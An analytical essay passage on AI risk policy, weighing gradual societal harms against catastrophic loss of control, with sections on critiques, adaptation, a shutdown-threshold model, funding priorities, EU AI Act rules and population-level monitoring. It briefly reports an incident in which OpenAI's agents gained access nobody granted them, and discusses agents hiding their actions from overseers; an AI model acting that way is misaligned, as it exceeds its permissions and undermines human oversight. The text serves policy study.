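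They draw a diagram of the routes from present AI to each kind of catastrophe. In the diagram, tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk they consider, so they suggest studying it first. They warn that such conclusions are speculative, because the diagram shows which things are connected but not how strongly.

### The missing public

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include too little about how societies work. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that worsens the harm but leave out feedback that would slow it. He also argues that they treat the public as passive, although people who lose jobs or freedom to a new technology often organise against it.

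Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects that many of the workers AI threatens will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He expects other people to depend on AI companies for their income and defend them. He therefore thinks open conflict is more likely than a gradual loss of power that people don't resist.

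He also doubts that the same process would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, while China's government has tighter control over companies. People's expectations could also change the outcome. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI is enough on its own to change society and redirect AI's development. A prediction of disempowerment could then prompt people to prevent it.

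Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit's group seems to have published a reply, but their original papers address part of the critique. Kasirzadeh's drawing of an accumulative collapse includes temporary recoveries, so she doesn't assume that every harm feeds the next without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI-powered police could make protest less effective. They also think that different national policies might not help much, because the countries that gave AI the most power could become the richest and strongest.

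These answers show that they considered resistance, but do not establish that it would fail. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which came out before the critique, proposes a more detailed mechanism. Public outrage makes human debate look inefficient, so governments delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to make those decisions, can no longer challenge the results, and eventually cannot reverse the change. Each step is possible, but the outcome requires all five. If each had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a one-in-three chance of happening.

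Jedlička's account is also incomplete, because he doesn't say when resistance would win. He acknowledges that some paths might still lead to disempowerment, and conflict over AI could even provide the shock that Kasirzadeh fears. His critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that a decline would be smooth, but less reason to expect a safe outcome.

### Whether societies would adapt

In the past, some institutions have recovered and others have failed. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as a substantial reason why both became democracies after two generations. But tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to influence governments and public attitudes, and whole economies depended on fossil fuels by the time people understood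 what they were doing to the climate.

Institutions that handle knowledge have mixed records too. arXiv changed its rules several times within a year as submissions rose, but it is too early to say whether this has worked. Stack Overflow has not regained the contributors it lost. But a society can cope with losing an institution if people find another way to do the same job.

Adaptation reduces the danger in the earlier example but doesn't remove it. Suppose the chance of failing to absorb a shock starts at 10 per cent, and people learn enough from each shock they survive to halve that chance. The chance of collapse over 20 years then falls from 18 per cent to about 12 per cent. About 9 of those 12 percentage points come from the first shock, before anyone has learned anything. Societies that prepare before the first shock would do better, but Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts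 to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

Past recoveries may also be a poor guide because we can only study the past from a world that survived. Jedlička, who relies heavily on history, warns against this survivorship bias. But the bias applies mainly to disasters that would have left no one to study them. Many local institutions and governments have failed without ending humanity, and people have studied those failures in detail.

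Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger reply. They argue that even brutal governments in the past needed workers, soldiers and officials, so people kept some influence over them, and a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI could do all that work, people would lose the bargaining power that made many recoveries possible. Those recoveries would then be much less reassuring, but only once AI had replaced most people. Until then, workers can strike and officials can refuse orders.

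The objection that societies adapt is strongest against Kasirzadeh's claim that a collapse would be permanent, since people have rebuilt after many terrible shocks. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, because people might lose their means of adapting.

### Whether gradual harms make loss of control more likely

Gradual harms could also make a sudden loss of control harder to prevent. Ord's personal judgement was that the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the coming century is one in ten. If gradual harms raised a risk of that size by a twentieth, they would add half a percentage point. Even a weak link between the two kinds of risk would therefore be important to anyone who accepts an estimate that high.

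Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen link gradual harm to catastrophe only indirectly. They argue that a misinformed public can lead to worse political decisions, which affect the response to every existential risk. The specific route they describe to a catastrophe with very advanced AI is an arms race, in which states or companies neglect safety to get ahead. Harm to knowledge might have a more direct effect on whether people notice a dangerous system or on how they respond to it, and these two possibilities are best considered separately.

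People who rely on AI might become worse at noticing its mistakes. If overseers of AI agents lost the skill of finding errors in code, for example, an agent could more easily hide what it was doing. Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that learners may not acquire this skill when a chatbot helps them, but it doesn't show that experienced overseers are getting worse.

Weaker research could also delay a warning. Evidence that a model behaves dangerously might go unread among thousands of other AI papers, or readers might dismiss it because they had seen too many unreliable papers. But companies can still discover problems through their own tests, and a striking result from a well-known laboratory would probably get attention.

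The effect on people's response is easier to model. Suppose officials receive an alarm about an AI system and can stop it only by shutting down computer networks that hospitals and power companies use. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the damage that a shutdown would prevent if it is, and *K* the damage from the shutdown itself. Officials who want to minimise expected damage should act when

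*p* > *K*/*L*.

If *L* is £100 billion and *K* is £5 billion, the officials should act once they are more than 5 per cent sure. If hospital staff and engineers have forgotten how to work without AI, *K* might rise to £20 billion. The officials should then wait until they are more than 20 per cent sure, and a fast-moving system could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that decision makers would be more likely to order an emergency shutdown when they needed to if society could better withstand one. Preserving people's ability to work without AI would therefore have some value as insurance, even if they rarely used it. The paper does not measure the size of this effect.

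Public trust probably matters less in the first hours of a loss of control, when a few engineers may be able to switch off the system without asking anyone. It would matter more if governments had to keep networks offline for weeks or persuade voters to accept lasting limits on AI. People who no longer believed official warnings might refuse to accept these measures. But if the public believed every warning, officials could shut down vital services over a false alarm, such as a router fault.

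The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that gradual harms are already weakening control. OpenAI missed the early signs because of poor communication and monitoring, and public distrust and lost skills don't seem to have contributed. Better monitoring tools could also make loss of control easier to notice.

No study has yet directly tested whether gradual harm can end in catastrophe. Researchers could randomly assign trainee overseers to learn with or without AI help for several months, then ask both groups to find sabotage the researchers had hidden in AI agents' work. Hospitals and power companies could also practise working without AI and record how long they took to restore essential services. Repeating these exercises every year would show whether shutdowns were becoming more disruptive as people relied more on AI.

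## Which risks get priority from researchers, laboratories and regulators

Funders, AI companies and regulators have to decide how much money and staff to devote to gradual harms and to loss of control before anyone knows how closely the two are linked. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* soon published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

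### The case for putting loss of control first

People who put loss of control first usually argue that it may be impossible to undo. A society could start repairing its scientific journals after ten years of neglect, but if it permanently lost control of its AI systems, it could repair only what those systems allowed. A fast takeover might also leave only days to respond, so people would have to prepare before they had conclusive evidence.

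*Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason for some people to work on the danger, but it doesn't establish how many should or whether their work would reduce the danger.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee nonetheless said that it could not rule out a catastrophe, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

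### The case for putting present harms first

Invented references, wrong answers and lost website visits already affect identifiable people, such as editors who have to reject papers with fake citations and publishers who lose readers. Researchers can count these harms, try a remedy and often find out within months whether it worked, which they can't do for human extinction.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that much of the academic case for existential risk is weak. They searched two databases in September 2024, found 233 papers and read the 81 that met their criteria. Many made bold claims with little support. Some, for example, defined uncontrollable AI as conscious or self-aware, which outsiders have no agreed way to check. Few discussed the power of large technology companies or how people might respond to AI. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to focus less on the worst conceivable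 outcome and more on how companies and governments already build AI into society, because any future catastrophe would have to develop from those conditions.

The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, although by its own account blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. It may therefore have missed the best arguments. The search also took place almost two years before the Hugging Face attack. Even if most people who write about a danger argue badly, the danger can still be real.

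How well researchers can measure a harm is a poor guide to its importance. Researchers can measure lost clicks precisely in a two-week experiment, but they might need decades to find out that a profession has stopped training experts. A funder who started with the best-measured harms would address lost clicks first, even though clicks could recover fastest.

### Preparing for harm whatever its source

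In the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a different way to set priorities. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also expect people to stay in control. If they are right, pollution of the information ecosystem, the decline of the free press and the loss of social trust matter far more than an AI takeover. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

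Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning they think the true risk may be zero and research could help to show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The true chance, if nobody intervened, was either zero or 100 per cent, and further measurements settled which. The chance of a nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that more observation probably can't predict. That research could resolve the uncertainty about misalignment is a reason to do it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy.

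Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger of catastrophic loss of control because organisations normally test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A system that misread instructions dangerously would fail the early tests, and its developers would shut it down and redesign it. The Hugging Face attack complicates this argument, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they gained access that nobody had given them. But OpenAI did stop them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects more broadly that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first.

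Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means limiting the damage from a shock and recovering from it, whatever caused it. Many of their proposals would help however AI develops, including protecting the free press and whistleblowers, building early-warning systems, and requiring companies to report harmful incidents. They reject nonproliferation, or limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, because it would concentrate power in a few companies and could fail as soon as one model leaked. As a review in the online law journal Jotwell points out, their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation.

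*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that restrictions gain little time because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. It also argues that governments neglect resilience because building it takes new laws, steady funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

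### Whether one programme can serve both aims

Some researchers think that nobody has to choose between work on gradual harms and work on loss of control. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that the two depend on each other. Making models safe requires institutions that can decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. If gradual harms weaken those institutions, societies will find it harder to coordinate against a catastrophe. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both known for their warnings about loss of control.

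Some measures address both dangers. Whistleblowers could reveal a dangerous agent or a chatbot's hidden effects on its users, and people who can find errors without AI are useful both as peer reviewers and as overseers of AI systems. But other policies reduce one danger and worsen the other. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing models that anyone can download, partly because this increases competition, but they accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A joint programme would therefore still have to set priorities.

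### Disagreements about facts, values and extra effort

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that an extra £10 million of research would cut that chance by a thousandth of its value. The research would save 80,000 lives on average. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in 100,000 would expect the same research to save only 80. This disagreement is factual, and evidence on whether AI agents resist being stopped could narrow it.

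Two people who both believed the 1 per cent figure might still disagree about values, which no experiment can settle. One might think extinction far worse than 8 billion deaths because it would also prevent all future lives, while the other might feel a stronger duty to people who are suffering now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy groups in the global North treat extinction as the most important risk.

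They might also disagree about how much the extra £10 million would achieve. If hundreds of people already worked on a problem, or nobody knew how to make progress on it, more money might change little. Spending on a smaller harm could then do more good if it had a cheap remedy that nobody had paid for, such as checking references before publication.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this one because nobody has similar past cases or a precise model for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They would choose policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. This is sensible advice for avoiding bad policies, but it is less useful to a funder who can afford only one of two harmless proposals.

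### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics often say that stories about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

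Reading about existential risks raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The clearest sign of distraction from those harms was in the second experiment, where people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the many hypotheses tested, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

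Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones but gave both about the same score for impact. Human extinction would be much worse than biased software, so the ten-point scale may have been a poor measure of how bad people thought each outcome would be.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop worrying about present harms, but they can't show whether money or regulators' time has moved from one problem to the other. A person can rate both risks higher, but an inspector's time spent on one isn't available for the other. Funding decisions also depend on a few officials, foundations and company boards, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. A better test would compare funders that started programmes on catastrophic risk with similar funders that did not, and check whether the first group cut its grants for other AI harms.

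Fears of extinction have reached lawmakers. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 warning almost word for word to the European Parliament. They also cite a Californian bill that the group behind the warning helped draft and the governor vetoed. But these examples don't show that the same politicians would otherwise have worked on invented references or lost skills.

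Warnings about extinction may not distract the public much from more immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who worry most about loss of control might therefore win more support by talking about harms closer to people's lives.

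### What European law counts as a systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

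Harm to "society as a whole" could include damage to public information. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses the Act's definition to sort the risks described in 86 academic documents into 13 categories, including "information" and "control". But the definition's words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" may exclude many gradual harms. Early chatbots could already write a passable paper or do a student's homework, so it is hard to argue that the resulting harms are specific to the most advanced models.

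Companies can follow a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) names four risks that every company signing this part must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For each risk, the company must define measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must take further precautions, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

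Of the risks the code names, only harmful manipulation directly concerns public information. The code describes it as the "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs, which fits a propaganda campaign much better than a chatbot's unintentional errors. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include false content and risks to democratic processes. But each company initially judges whether such a risk is systemic for its own model. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts also named violations of fundamental rights as a risk.

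The code lists features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, including having wide reach, developing quickly, being hard to reverse and allowing a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm. Large numbers of weak papers have wide reach, but they build up slowly and result from the choices of thousands of authors.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Zacherl 2025, an unofficial online copy). The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the Act's own reporting duty is so limited that even events like the Hugging Face attack might go unreported. A slow loss of skills is even harder to report because it doesn't happen in a single event.

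### Platforms and laboratories

The EU's Digital Services Act covers gradual harms better because its strictest duties depend on how many people use a service. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Google Search, must assess every year how they affect civic debate, elections, public health and media pluralism, among other things. They must reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit, and approved researchers can request their data. A chatbot is covered only if it legally counts as a platform or search engine and has enough users. The threshold is also based on size, and the law sets no level of misinformation at which a company must act.

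AI companies' own safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, covers potentially catastrophic risks and draws mainly on the EU code, but also on elements common to companies' existing policies. Companies have disagreed about persuasion. OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked under its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added a form of it, harmful manipulation, to its own framework that September.

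This focus makes some sense, because a company can delay a model that might help someone build a weapon but can do much less about a harm that depends on what its rivals' users do. The table shows who has to act under these European rules and who could act where the rules impose no specific duty.

| Harm | Threshold for action | Duty to measure | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Levels set by each company | Yes, for companies that sign the code | EU AI Office |
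| Deliberate mass manipulation | Levels set by each company | Yes, for companies that sign the code | EU AI Office |
| Wrong or uniform answers | No fixed level | Partial, mainly for very large platforms and search engines | European Commission |
| Lost visits to websites | None | No specific duty | Competition authorities, if a company abuses its position |
| Weak papers and invented references | None | None | Each journal or preprint server |
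| Lost skills | None | None | Schools and professional bodies, each for its own members |
| Narrower research and less varied training text | None | None | None |

### Why a test of one model misses shared harms

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast a single toxic answer, which a developer can train a model to avoid, with a million well-written submissions to a government agency. Each submission may be harmless and follow every rule, but the agency has no time to read them all.

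Suppose an agency can read *C* = 10,000 public comments a month, and people write 3,000 comments with each of five companies' chatbots. If *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the numbers written with each chatbot, the number left unread each month is

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ − *C* = 5,000.

Every comment could be accurate and sincere, so each model would pass a test of its output. Each company could also truthfully report that its own users had not overwhelmed the agency. To find the problem, someone would have to count the comments from all five companies' users and know how many the agency could read.

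A tester who asks a chatbot one question may get a sensible answer but can't tell that millions of other people received the same one. Trials with people can find some harms that tests of a model's output miss, as Bastani and colleagues' trial with students did. But a trial in one school can't show what happens to a profession when most of its future members learn with chatbots.

### What monitoring a whole population would require

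The code already requires companies to gather information about a model's effects after release. It suggests collecting user feedback, watching public forums and supporting outside researchers, but these are only examples. Each company monitors its own model, so to detect a shared harm, somebody would have to combine information from all the main companies, including how many people use their models for which tasks. Companies could provide totals instead of individual conversations to protect users' privacy.

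Researchers would also need measurements from before the change and a comparison group that had not yet experienced it. Google unintentionally created such a group when it launched AI Overviews in the United States before Germany. Regulators could ask companies to stagger major launches.

Slow changes are hard to detect early. Suppose 80 per cent of trainee doctors can pass a test without using AI, and this share falls by one percentage point a year. Researchers would have to test about 26,000 trainees at the start and another 26,000 a year later to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, at the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. If they waited five years, about 1,100 each time would be enough, but by then a quarter of trainees would fail.

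Collecting news reports of AI failures would be much cheaper, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these collections include only the failures journalists choose to cover. A national statistics office could run repeated surveys and skills tests more reliably, though it would usually have no power to change how people use AI. Another body would need that power, and governments would have to agree in advance which results it should act on.
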